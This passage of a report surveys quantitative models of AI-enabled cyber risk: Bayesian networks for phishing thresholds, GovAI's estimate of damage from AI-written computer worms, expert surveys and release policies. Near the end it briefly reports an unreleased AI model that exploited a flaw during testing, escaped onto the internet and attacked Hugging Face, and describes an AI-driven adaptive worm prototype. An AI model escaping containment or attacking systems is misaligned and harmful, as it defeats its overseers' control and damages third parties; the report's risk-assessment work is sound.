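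The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which the researchers say would require a different modelling method. AI could help attackers plan an operation or decide what to do next, but the benchmarks test this only indirectly, through multi-step tasks.

These gaps bias the results in different directions. Better defences would reduce damage, while new attacks and rare disasters would increase it. Widening the ranges around the existing estimates would not correct for these gaps.

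### How far to rely on the numbers

Murray and colleagues call their results "illustrative" and say readers should not treat them as forecasts of real risk in the coming years. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to prioritise.

Comparing the state-of-the-art and saturated levels within one scenario is the most reliable comparison, because the same simulated experts supplied both sets of estimates. Comparing either level with the baseline is less reliable, since the estimates come from different sources and use different ranges. Ranking the nine scenarios by uplift is less reliable still, because the narrower ranges affected some models more than others. A security team could reasonably use the results to choose which assumptions to investigate, but the fall in damage in the espionage and large-company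 ransomware models does not justify cutting spending on defences against those attacks.

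## A Bayesian network for phishing and risk thresholds

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs a risk threshold as well as an estimate of damage. The threshold is the level of risk above which the developer will add safeguards, restrict access or hold the system back. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviews the thresholds AI companies already use, proposes defining them with Bayesian networks, and outlines a network for phishing, the crime for which SaferAI's simulated experts predicted the largest proportional rise in damage among amateurs.

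### What company thresholds leave undefined

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Jackson and colleagues found that company frameworks draw on similar elements, such as the attacker's skill, the discovery of unknown software flaws, attacks on infrastructure and the automation of whole operations. But companies apply them differently. Amazon's threshold refers to moderately skilled attackers, Google DeepMind's and Meta's to highly skilled ones, and Microsoft's to both low-skilled and highly skilled ones. An AI system that greatly helped novices but not experts could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

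Only a few frameworks contained numbers:

| Company | Quantity in the framework |
|---|---|
| Magic | A tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks |
| Meta | Finding flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average |
| OpenAI (2023 draft) | More than a twofold time saving on key tasks in cyber operations |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI later removed its number, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The numbers also measure different things. If labour is the main cost, an AI system that cut a 72-day attack to 30 days would exceed OpenAI's old limit but not Magic's, which would require cutting it to about seven days. xAI's figure is the only one that measures harm, but to turn it into a risk threshold, a developer also has to decide how likely a billion-dollar attack must be before it acts.

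Some frameworks use undefined words such as "meaningful" and do not specify who is using the AI. A system that can attack a well-defended company when an expert directs it may be unable to do so for a novice, so the test result depends on which user the testers assume.

The baseline is often unclear too. Many companies ask whether a new AI system adds risk compared with systems already available. Jackson and colleagues warn that this comparison can gradually normalise unacceptable risk. For example, if each new system raises the risk by 10% over the one before, and a company considers 10% acceptable, ten releases will raise the risk about 2.6-fold though no single release crosses the threshold.

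Jackson and colleagues also argue that companies pay too much attention to novel, spectacular attacks, and worry that they will overlook gradual improvements in ordinary crime. They cite Meta's threshold for an AI that can break into a fully patched, well-defended network by itself, which they considered unlikely at the time. Novel capabilities became harder to dismiss in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model autonomously found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Their concern about ordinary crime still holds, because a fraudster who can talk an employee into revealing a password does not need an unknown flaw.

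### The nodes of the phishing network

Jackson and colleagues begin with a sample threshold. An AI system crosses it if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it causes a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat landscape. They admit that this wording has some of the faults they criticise, and propose replacing its vague terms with measurable variables.

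They divide the threshold into six areas: finding flaws, developing exploits, stealing passwords, studying targets, improving attackers' code and processes, and social engineering. They develop only the last area, which includes phishing and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The table pairs each of the phishing branch's five sample nodes with relevant evidence from their case study.

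| Node | What it represents | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI linguistic mastery | How well AI writes in a suitable language, style and tone | Benchmarks |
| Lure credibility | How convincing the phishing message is | Experiments that measure click rates |
| Threat-actor profile | Who the attackers are and what they can do | Threat intelligence, studies of how much AI helps people at different skill levels |
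| Defence detection rate | How many phishing attempts defences catch | Tests of filters on ordinary and personalised messages |
| Defender adaptation speed | How quickly defenders respond to new methods | Time taken to contain attacks, how often organisations retrain their filters |

Each node would have a small set of possible states. Jackson and colleagues describe a node with four states for the increase in phishing volume due to AI. The probabilities of these states may depend on the availability of AI tools with offensive capabilities and on how well current filters work. An AI system's ability to write convincing messages and use outside information would affect the attack's chance of success. The final node could have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the network would calculate the probability of each.

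Even a small network needs many probabilities. If the volume node has four states and depends on two nodes with three states each, there are nine combinations to cover. Each combination requires three probabilities (the fourth follows because they must add up to 100%), for a total of 27. If the volume node also depended on a third node with three states, the total would rise to 81.

### Which probabilities have data behind them

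The evidence is strongest for the volume of phishing. Jackson and colleagues cite the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, which observed 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. This fourfold increase is little evidence of AI's effect, because the period starts more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and the totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The counts could provide a baseline for the volume node, but someone would still have to judge how much of the increase to attribute to AI.

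For lure credibility, Jackson and colleagues cite the 54% click rate in Heiding and colleagues' small 2024 experiment. They contrast it with a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson, in which AI matched human experts' 30% click rate only under optimistic assumptions. But the much larger university experiment described earlier found a 10% click rate for AI-personalised emails. Basing the node on Heiding and colleagues' experiment alone would have led to far too much confidence about how persuasive AI is.

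Detection rates vary even more. Heiding and colleagues, whose best AI detector caught 97.25% of phishing emails, found that AI models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. When researchers at Teesside University tested commercial filters with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, Yahoo blocked 90%, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. But Yahoo also marked 58–66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, which few businesses would accept.

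Jackson and colleagues suggest combining such data with expert judgement by treating an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks filters catch 60% of AI phishing emails and the modeller gives this estimate the weight of 20 emails, so that it counts as 12 catches out of 20. If Gmail received all 63 test emails and caught nine, the combined estimate is 21 out of 83, or 25%. With Yahoo's 57 catches, it would be 69 out of 83, or 83%. In this example, the choice of email provider affects the result far more than the expert's opinion does.

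The link from an AI system's test results to attackers' success is the weakest part of the Bayesian network. Hacking competitions can test technical skill, question-and-answer tests can measure knowledge, and simulated computer networks can show whether an AI system sustains a long operation. Red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system's safeguards, can measure how easily criminals could get it to write phishing messages. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for turning any of these results into a probability. For phishing, experiments with real recipients would be more informative than another hacking benchmark.

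### Updating the network for a more capable AI system

An invented example with four nodes shows how an update works. AI linguistic mastery (ordinary or expert) affects lure credibility (low or high). Lure credibility and defence detection (strong or weak) together affect whether successful phishing attacks double within a year.

Before testing a new AI system, the modeller thinks there is a 30% chance that it writes at an expert level. The chance that attackers' lures are highly credible is 20% with an ordinary system and 70% with an expert one. There is a 60% chance that detection is strong. The chance that attacks double is:

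| | Strong detection | Weak detection |
|---|---|---|
| Low lure credibility | 5% | 30% |
| High lure credibility | 30% | 60% |

The chance of highly credible lures is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% = 35%. Averaging over strong and weak detection, the chance that attacks double is 15% with low credibility and 42% with high credibility. The overall chance is therefore

**0.65 × 15% + 0.35 × 42% = 24%**

Tests then establish that the AI system does write at an expert level. The modeller sets the first node to "expert", which raises the chance of highly credible lures from 35% to 70%. The chance that attacks double becomes

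**0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 42% = 34%**

If the developer had decided in advance to accept no more than a 30% chance, the system would now be over the limit.

The modeller can also change one node at a time to see which matters most, a method called sensitivity analysis.

| What the modeller learns | Chance that attacks double |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 24% |
| The AI system writes at an ordinary level | 20% |
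| The AI system writes at an expert level | 34% |
| Detection is strong | 14% |
| Detection is weak | 41% |
| Expert-level AI and strong detection | 23% |
| Expert-level AI and weak detection | 51% |

In this example, the quality of detection makes about twice as much difference as the quality of the AI system's writing, so the developer would learn more from testing email filters than from running another writing test. The Bayesian network has an advantage here over a threshold based only on capability, which would ignore the filters.

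However, the decision depends on judgements that experts could dispute. If an expert-level AI system had a 50% chance of producing highly credible lures instead of 70%, the final result would be 28.5%, and the developer could release the system.

### Reasoning from an outcome back to its causes

Jackson and colleagues also want to use networks to trace an outcome to its likely causes. Suppose successful phishing attacks do double, and nobody yet knows why. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a possible cause is

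**P(cause | outcome) = P(cause) × P(outcome | cause) / P(outcome)**

In the example, the chance that detection was weak rises from 40% to about 66% (0.40 × 40.5% / 24.45%). If nobody has tested the AI system, the chance that it writes at an expert level rises from 30% to about 42%. Investigators would therefore have good reason to look at the filters first.

Their findings about the filters would also change the estimated chance that the AI system writes at an expert level. If the filters turned out to be weak, that chance would fall from 42% to 38%, because weak filters would partly explain the increase. If the filters turned out to be strong, it would rise to 49%. A checklist that scored AI capability and defences separately would not capture this effect.

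The 42% is the probability that the AI system has a certain ability, not the share of new attacks that AI caused. The calculation includes only the causes in the network. If attacks doubled because criminals had obtained a huge list of stolen email addresses, the result would wrongly implicate the AI system and the filters.

SaferAI's researchers warn against this kind of backward calculation with their own networks, which lack estimates of what happens after a tactic fails. The calculation is possible in the phishing example only because the network gives the probability of the outcome for every combination of states, including those in which attackers' lures are poor. A larger network would need many more such estimates, often for situations with little data.

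### Limits and alternatives

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian network greatly simplifies reality. They cite SaferAI's success-or-failure nodes, which leave out partial successes. They also warn that some industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing because the companies that publish them sell protection. Their remedy is to combine several kinds of sources, which helps only if the sources don't share a bias.

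Researchers also have to keep a network's structure up to date, as well as its numbers. If phishing moved from email to a coordinated mix of texts, calls and emails, the network would need new nodes, not just a more accurate estimate of how many emails filters catch. Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so a single set of nodes can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Modellers can represent this with separate nodes for each month or year, but that multiplies the number of estimates they need.

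Checking the result is difficult because there is no dataset of intolerable AI cyber risks. Jackson and colleagues propose several partial tests, including whether the network matches known attack chains, covers the important variables, is consistent with red-teaming results and predicts new incidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but it would require many incidents. One AI-run espionage campaign would hardly help researchers choose between a network that assigned it a 10% probability and one that assigned it 30%.

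Jackson and colleagues considered three other methods:

- **Qualitative labels:** charts that rate risks as low, medium or high are simple, but they depend on subjective interpretation and can miss small changes in AI capability.
- **Fault trees:** their fixed structure makes them hard to update.
- **Monte Carlo simulation:** this can represent a wide range of outcomes, but Jackson and colleagues say it typically needs established historical data.

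The case against Monte Carlo simulation is weak, because modellers can combine it with a Bayesian network, which needs the same scarce information about attackers and victims. SaferAI runs simulations on its Bayesian networks, using distributions that come partly from experts. The main advantage of a Bayesian network here is that people can see each assumption and update it when evidence arrives.

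Researchers have used Bayesian networks on other problems with little data, including ship collisions and accidents that spread through chemical plants. These examples show that experts can build a useful network without a long record of disasters. But criminals adapt to defences, so estimates about cybercrime will probably go out of date sooner than estimates about accidents.

### Defensive uses of AI

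The phishing network has nodes for detection and for how quickly defenders adapt, so it can include benefits that a test of capability alone would leave out. Jackson and colleagues describe defensive AI as potentially "overwhelmingly effective at scale", citing the 97.25% detection rate. They also say defenders should estimate what a countermeasure costs and how likely organisations are to use it properly. The Teesside results support this caution, since even an excellent AI detector protects only people whose email provider uses it.

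Whether an update counts these benefits depends on the arrows. In the invented example, a more capable AI system helps only attackers. Suppose it also raises the chance of strong detection from 60% to 80%, because email providers use it too. The chance that attacks double is then

**0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 36% = 28%**

This is higher than the 20% for an ordinary AI system, but lower than the 34% without the defensive benefit and below the developer's 30% limit. Leaving out one arrow would therefore have changed the decision. But the size of the defensive benefit is hard to predict. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), the American think tank CNAS found that AI had historically benefited defenders but that increasingly autonomous systems could shift the advantage to attackers. An arrow that was right for older systems may therefore be wrong for the next one.

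### Who decides what is intolerable

The network offers a format for a risk threshold, but a developer could not yet use it as one. A usable threshold would need an outcome that outsiders can measure, well-supported probabilities, a limit, and an action to take when the risk exceeds that limit. Jackson and colleagues provide a way to organise the probabilities, but they say companies and regulators would still have to specify which results trigger closer monitoring, restrictions on release or other measures.

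They also argue that statistics can't determine what risk is intolerable. AI developers and governments control the risk, while the people who receive phishing emails have little say, and public pressure may take years to change safety standards. If a developer sets its own limit, it should at least publish the limit before testing. Otherwise, a company whose system came out at 34% could set the limit at 35% after seeing the result.

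## GovAI's estimate of damage from AI-enabled computer worms

GovAI's worm model comes closer to providing a usable risk threshold than Jackson and colleagues' phishing model does. Halstead and Righetti describe one possible result of a frontier AI test and estimate how much extra damage would follow each year.

GovAI's estimate covers data-damaging worms, which spread by themselves from one computer to another and wipe, encrypt or corrupt the data on each one. The researchers focus on attacks that cause more than $1 billion in economic damage. They leave out harms that are hard to price, such as effects on health or international relations.

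### Why the researchers chose worms

Halstead and Righetti count only two attacks on this scale since 2009, but think these may have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever. They also think many people would release such a worm if they could. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to millions of computers. Then software companies introduced better email filters and made security updates automatic, and amateurs stopped releasing worms.

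Worms also suit this kind of modelling because they seem to depend on one main skill, unlike an attack on a national power grid. Choosing an attack that suits the modelling makes the result a poor guide to how much AI helps with cybercrime in general, as it does for Google DeepMind's and SaferAI's results.

The skill is writing elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and Halstead and Righetti call it elite if it meets four conditions:

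- It infects a computer without the user clicking or opening anything.
- It lets the attacker run their own code on that computer from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's permissions.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

A worm with such an exploit doesn't depend on people making mistakes, and it has the permissions to destroy backups as well as ordinary files.

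### The leak of 2017

The main evidence that elite exploits are the bottleneck comes from the leak of EternalBlue, an elite Windows exploit developed by the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit and published it on April 14, 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw.

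North Korean hackers launched the WannaCry worm on May 12. It spread using EternalBlue, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. On June 27, Russian hackers launched NotPetya, which used EternalBlue and another of the leaked exploits. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their data. No comparable worm had appeared in the eight years before the leak, and Halstead and Righetti found none after NotPetya.

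Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, and the researchers estimate that developing one costs $100,000 to $1 million. A lone professional hacker (OC2) has about $10,000 to spend on an operation. If the tens of thousands of hackers at this level could write elite exploits, the price would collapse.

But the leak is also evidence that building such a worm takes more than an exploit. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang turned it into a comparable worm before most users had installed the patch. Even the state team behind WannaCry made many errors. NotPetya is a less clear case than WannaCry because it entered companies through tampered accounting software and spread partly with stolen passwords.

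Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months of work, not counting its exploit, EternalBlue. They don't know how many people developed the exploit, so they try one, three and five. With the middle assumptions, the exploit took 36 person-months and the rest of the worm took 12, so the exploit was 75% of the work. With the most extreme combinations, its share ranges from about a third to 95%. Google DeepMind's researchers, who ranked attack stages by their share of the cost, would call the exploit a bottleneck in every case. It is less certain that the exploit took more work than everything else combined.

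It is also unclear what the leak changed for the two states. They may have been unable to write such exploits, or they may have had some and saved them for spying. Elite exploits were scarce in both cases, but if states were saving them, AI could increase the number of worms just by making exploits so easy to produce that states no longer need to save them.

### What the worms cost, and what a worse one might cost

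For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mostly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the losses of eight companies that the worm hit and compared those companies' customers with similar unaffected firms. Direct losses were $1.8 billion and customers' losses were $7.3 billion, or about $12 billion in total in 2026 dollars. The study leaves out companies in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. It also counts sales that may only have moved to a rival or to a later month. A rougher method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

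There is less evidence on the cost of WannaCry. Scaling up from the cost to English hospitals gives an estimate of about $1 billion worldwide. Assuming each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection gives about $4 billion, which the researchers treat as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each computer.

Both worms could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an off switch that a security researcher triggered by accident after about seven hours, and NotPetya's authors had designed it to hit Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti compare several estimates of what a worse version might have cost in 2017:

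| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that nobody responds and the worm never slows down |
| The whole world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion | Nobody can verify the Ukrainian figure |
| The worm destroys 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
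| Scenarios from Lloyd's, the insurance market | $85–193 billion | The worm spreads by email, without an elite exploit |

In the WannaCry calculation, the number of infections doubled every 1.2 hours, so four extra hours multiply the damage by ten. The replacement-cost figure of $25 billion seems to be a mistake, because replacing 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. The researchers give the most weight to the Lloyd's scenarios and conclude that damage of around $100 billion is plausible.

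Security has improved since then. Microsoft claimed that WannaCry infected no known users of Windows 10, its newest system at the time, and modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting thousands of others. Halstead and Righetti therefore use about $150 billion as an upper bound for a worm released today. Their lower bound is $10 billion in one part of the report and $1 billion in another. The $10 billion figure is as high as the cost of the most expensive worm they could document.

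### The condition and the survey

The estimates depend on a hypothetical result that Halstead and Righetti call Elite Exploit Uplift. In this hypothetical, a study at the end of 2025 finds that 25% of OC2 hackers, working full time for three months with frontier AI, can find a flaw and write an elite exploit for it. Halstead and Righetti assume by default that the AI is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it, and has no safeguards.

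This condition is much more specific than SaferAI's benchmark levels. It describes what people can do with AI, so nobody has to guess how much a system with a given score on hacking puzzles would help a criminal. But it is hard to test, because a developer would need to recruit many skilled hackers for three months to find out whether its system met it.

The researchers made their own estimates and ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

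| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July–August 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 13 | 13 |
| Experts | 8, two of whom answered a shorter version | 4 |
| Questions | Capability and willingness over three months, total risk, release policies | Capability and willingness over 12 months |

The experts read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates, and received about $700 on average. They could not discuss their answers, unlike the human experts in SaferAI's study. They were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. The second wave had only four experts, so one person's change of mind could move the median a lot.

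### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, which correspond to operational capacity levels OC1 to OC5. For each class, they estimate the probability that its members could build a data-damaging worm within a year (capability) and the probability that at least one of them would release it if they could (willingness). The chance of an attack from class *i* is

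**pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ**

The chance that at least one class attacks is one minus the chance that none of them does:

**P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)**

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected annual damage from the first major worm. The researchers estimate damage only from the first because they can't predict how it would affect later ones. It might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their defences.

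The two parts of capability are writing the elite exploit and doing the rest of the work. The table gives the researchers' median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. The last column is the product of the three percentages in each row.

| Class | Estimated number | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
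| OC1 | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2 | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| OC3 | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| OC4 | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| OC5 | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The combined chance is about 4.2% a year. Multiplying that by damage of $40 billion, which is near the middle of the $10–150 billion range on a logarithmic scale, gives a baseline of about $1.7 billion a year. For comparison, the two worms since 2009 together cost about $11 billion, or roughly $0.7 billion a year. The full calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, so these products of medians only approximate its result.

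The OC2 row shows how AI enters the model. At baseline, the chance of an attack by a lone professional is

**0.1% × 8% × 85% = 0.007%**

which corresponds to about $3 million a year. If AI raises the first number to 25% and changes nothing else, the chance becomes

**25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7%**

and expected damage from this class rises to $680 million a year. The remaining obstacle is the 8%. If AI also raised that to 50%, expected damage would be about $4.3 billion. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that could write elite exploits would probably help with the rest too, since both depend on coding ability. Much of the risk from lone hackers depends on whether they are right.

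The model's weakest point is how it treats large classes. The researchers assume that everyone in a class is equally capable, so they treat the 25% success rate in the hypothetical study as a 25% chance that the whole class can succeed. Willingness is also capped at 100%, whether two people want to release a worm or a hundred do. If each willing OC2 hacker independently had a 2% chance of being able to write the exploit and do the rest, the chance that at least one is able would be 4% with two willing hackers and 87% with a hundred. The published formula could never give more than 2%. SaferAI's risk equation has a separate factor for the number of attackers, and the GovAI researchers write that, in retrospect, including one might have been better.

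### Two ways of estimating the increase

According to the risk model, Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm. That range covers the central estimates of the researchers, the experts and the superforecasters. The uncertainty is wider, since each group's 90% interval for expected damage spans one to two orders of magnitude. For instance, an estimate of $3 billion might have an interval from $300 million to $30 billion.

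Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents about the total risk directly, in case the model left something out or combined its parts wrongly. The first wave therefore included both kinds of question, the test that SaferAI had hoped to run. The direct answers were:

| Median answer for 2026 | Baseline | With Elite Exploit Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
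| Same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| Same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The answers about a $10 billion worm fit the risk model well. Assuming damage of $10–100 billion per worm, the researchers calculate expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' baseline chances (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million from the superforecasters' ($110 million to $7.8 billion). If those chances rise by the ratios in the table and the damage per worm stays the same, expected annual damage increases by about $6 billion for experts and $2 billion for superforecasters.

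The answers about total damage are much higher. Halstead and Righetti find the baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible because they are about ten times the historical average, and smaller worms are unlikely to make up the difference. The high answers may partly reflect people's difficulty with tiny probabilities. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. If the damage were $3 trillion, that chance would add $3 billion to expected damage. A 0.01% chance would add only $300 million, but few people can tell the two probabilities apart.

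The ratios are therefore more credible than the totals. Even so, a threefold increase in risk is hard to compare with a legal limit when nobody can measure the risk to within a factor of ten. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Like xAI's threshold, both figures specify an amount of harm but not an acceptable probability of it, and the researchers leave that question open.

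### Who would release a worm?

All three groups thought that lone hackers would be willing to release a worm and that OC5 states could already build one. They disagreed on nearly everything about the actors in between, and on how restrained the most capable states are.

| Median estimate | Researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one OC3 group is willing | 4% | 60% | 90% |
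| At least one OC4 state is willing | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| At least one OC5 state is willing | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| OC3 groups can write elite exploits | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| OC4 states can write elite exploits | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| OC2 hackers can do the rest | 8% | 0% | 7% |

Experts within the same group also disagreed widely. Some gave OC4 states a 1–5% chance of being able to write elite exploits, while others put it above 50%.

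Halstead and Righetti base their low estimates of willingness on what gangs and states have done. The criminals behind the 2008 Conficker worm infected around 10 million computers, drew attention from security researchers worldwide, and never used the worm for a major attack. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and Russia hasn't released a similar worm since. North Korea collected only about $250,000 in ransoms from WannaCry, whereas it stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted attack. These are good reasons to expect restraint from gangs and governments that want money or have something to lose. They apply less well to terrorist groups, which the researchers also place in OC3, or to a state at war.

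The medians can also be used to check the direct answers. The next table shows the formula's results for each group's medians, first as they stand and then assuming that every attacker can write an elite exploit, with the other medians unchanged.

| Source of the medians | Chance of a major worm at baseline | Chance if everyone can write elite exploits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4% | 15% | 3.6 |
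| Experts | 38% | 56% | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters | 26% | 60% | 2.3 |

When asked directly, the median expert expected the risk to rise 3.5-fold. The experts' answers about the separate parts of the risk imply a rise of only 1.5-fold, even if AI gives everyone elite exploits. The median expert thought that lone hackers had almost no chance of doing the rest of the work an attack requires, and that states already able to write exploits were quite likely to attack. The experts' medians also imply a 38% baseline chance of a major worm, compared with 12% for a $10 billion worm when asked directly.

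Several things could explain the gap. The experts may have assumed that AI would help with every part of the worm. Different experts answered in each wave, and multiplying medians can distort the result. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that the two methods confirm each other.

Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement about the size of the risk, but some of that agreement results from how they built the estimates. All three versions of the risk model use their damage figures. They also moved several of their own uncertain capability estimates, including those for OC3 and OC4 exploits, towards the survey answers. Agreement on these damage and capability figures therefore adds little evidence.

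The attacker's identity matters for policy as well as for the total damage estimate. A safeguard that stops lone hackers is very useful if they are the main source of new risk, but does little against a worm from an intelligence agency.

### Patches and the race with defenders

The risk model leaves out AI's benefits to defenders because Halstead and Righetti couldn't find a reliable way to include them. Both sides can use AI to find flaws, and it can then help attackers write exploits faster and software companies write patches faster. But millions of people and companies then have to install the patches, and AI does less to speed that up.

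Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. The researchers think installation is much faster now, with 90% of users of popular software protected within two weeks to three months. They expect more capable AI to increase the risk of worms during that window. Later, it could reduce the risk, because companies can use it to fix flaws before releasing new software. They expect this benefit to begin 6 to 12 months after the AI becomes available.

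The survey's first wave compared two policies with releasing an open-weight model without safeguards:

- **Restricted access:** the developer keeps the model on its own computers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to stop people from getting around the refusals.
- **A head start for defenders:** four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers get the unrestricted model four months early, after which anyone can download it.

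The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm. Individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected almost no effect. They thought refusals would mainly stop amateurs and lone professionals, since a capable group could get around them or steal the model. Several doubted that four months was long enough to find and fix so many flaws, and some argued that the eventual open release would undo most of the benefit.

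The researchers' timetable supports the doubts about a four-month head start. Four months is long enough to install patches for flaws that defenders find at the beginning, but the researchers expect safer new software to take 6 to 12 months to start replacing the old. A longer head start might work better, but the survey didn't test one.

### What changed in 2026

When respondents answered the survey, AI was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to write working exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, even with some of the browser's protections removed. Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

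Like that Windows exploit, WannaCry and NotPetya used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. An attacker who can write an exploit that quickly after a patch is released can use a worm for nearly the whole time that users take to install the patch, without having to discover an unknown flaw.

Halstead and Righetti found no published Mythos exploit that met all four of their conditions. One came close because it gave full control of a computer remotely and without any action by the user, but it worked on FreeBSD, an operating system with far fewer than 10 million installations. Anthropic reported these results itself, and its specialists produced them with very large computing budgets. They are therefore weak evidence about what a quarter of OC2 hackers could do in three months.

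Anthropic first offered Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. Because no version without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, Halstead and Righetti think the world had not reached Elite Exploit Uplift. But they find it "difficult to rule out" that an unrestricted, open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it. In the survey, the median superforecaster expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, according to the report's summary (the main text gives 2030 and 2032). The researchers now think those dates look too late.

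The baseline is also out of date, because it assumed no progress in AI after the survey. The worm model multiplies capability by human willingness, and some of its numbers are low because people fear prison or retaliation. It leaves out attacks that no person chose to launch, a risk that later incidents point to. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that an unreleased AI model had found and exploited an unknown flaw during a test, escaped onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The flaw was in a specialised tool for managing software packages, so the incident is not evidence of an elite exploit, but no person had decided to attack Hugging Face.

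Other new research casts doubt on whether the need for an elite exploit is a bottleneck. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype worm that uses AI to work out its attacks as it spreads, instead of following fixed instructions. Scientific American reports that the researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment and that it does not depend on a single weakness. If such a worm could combine many ordinary flaws, its author would not need an elite exploit.

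Halstead and Righetti excluded worms that change their own code after release, but warned that these might become dangerous at a lower level of AI capability than the one they modelled. A prototype in an isolated network is not evidence that such a worm could get past the defences of real companies. The worm would also need access to a capable AI system while it spread, which might slow it down or give defenders something to shut off. But a developer that tested only for elite exploits could miss this other way of causing the same damage.
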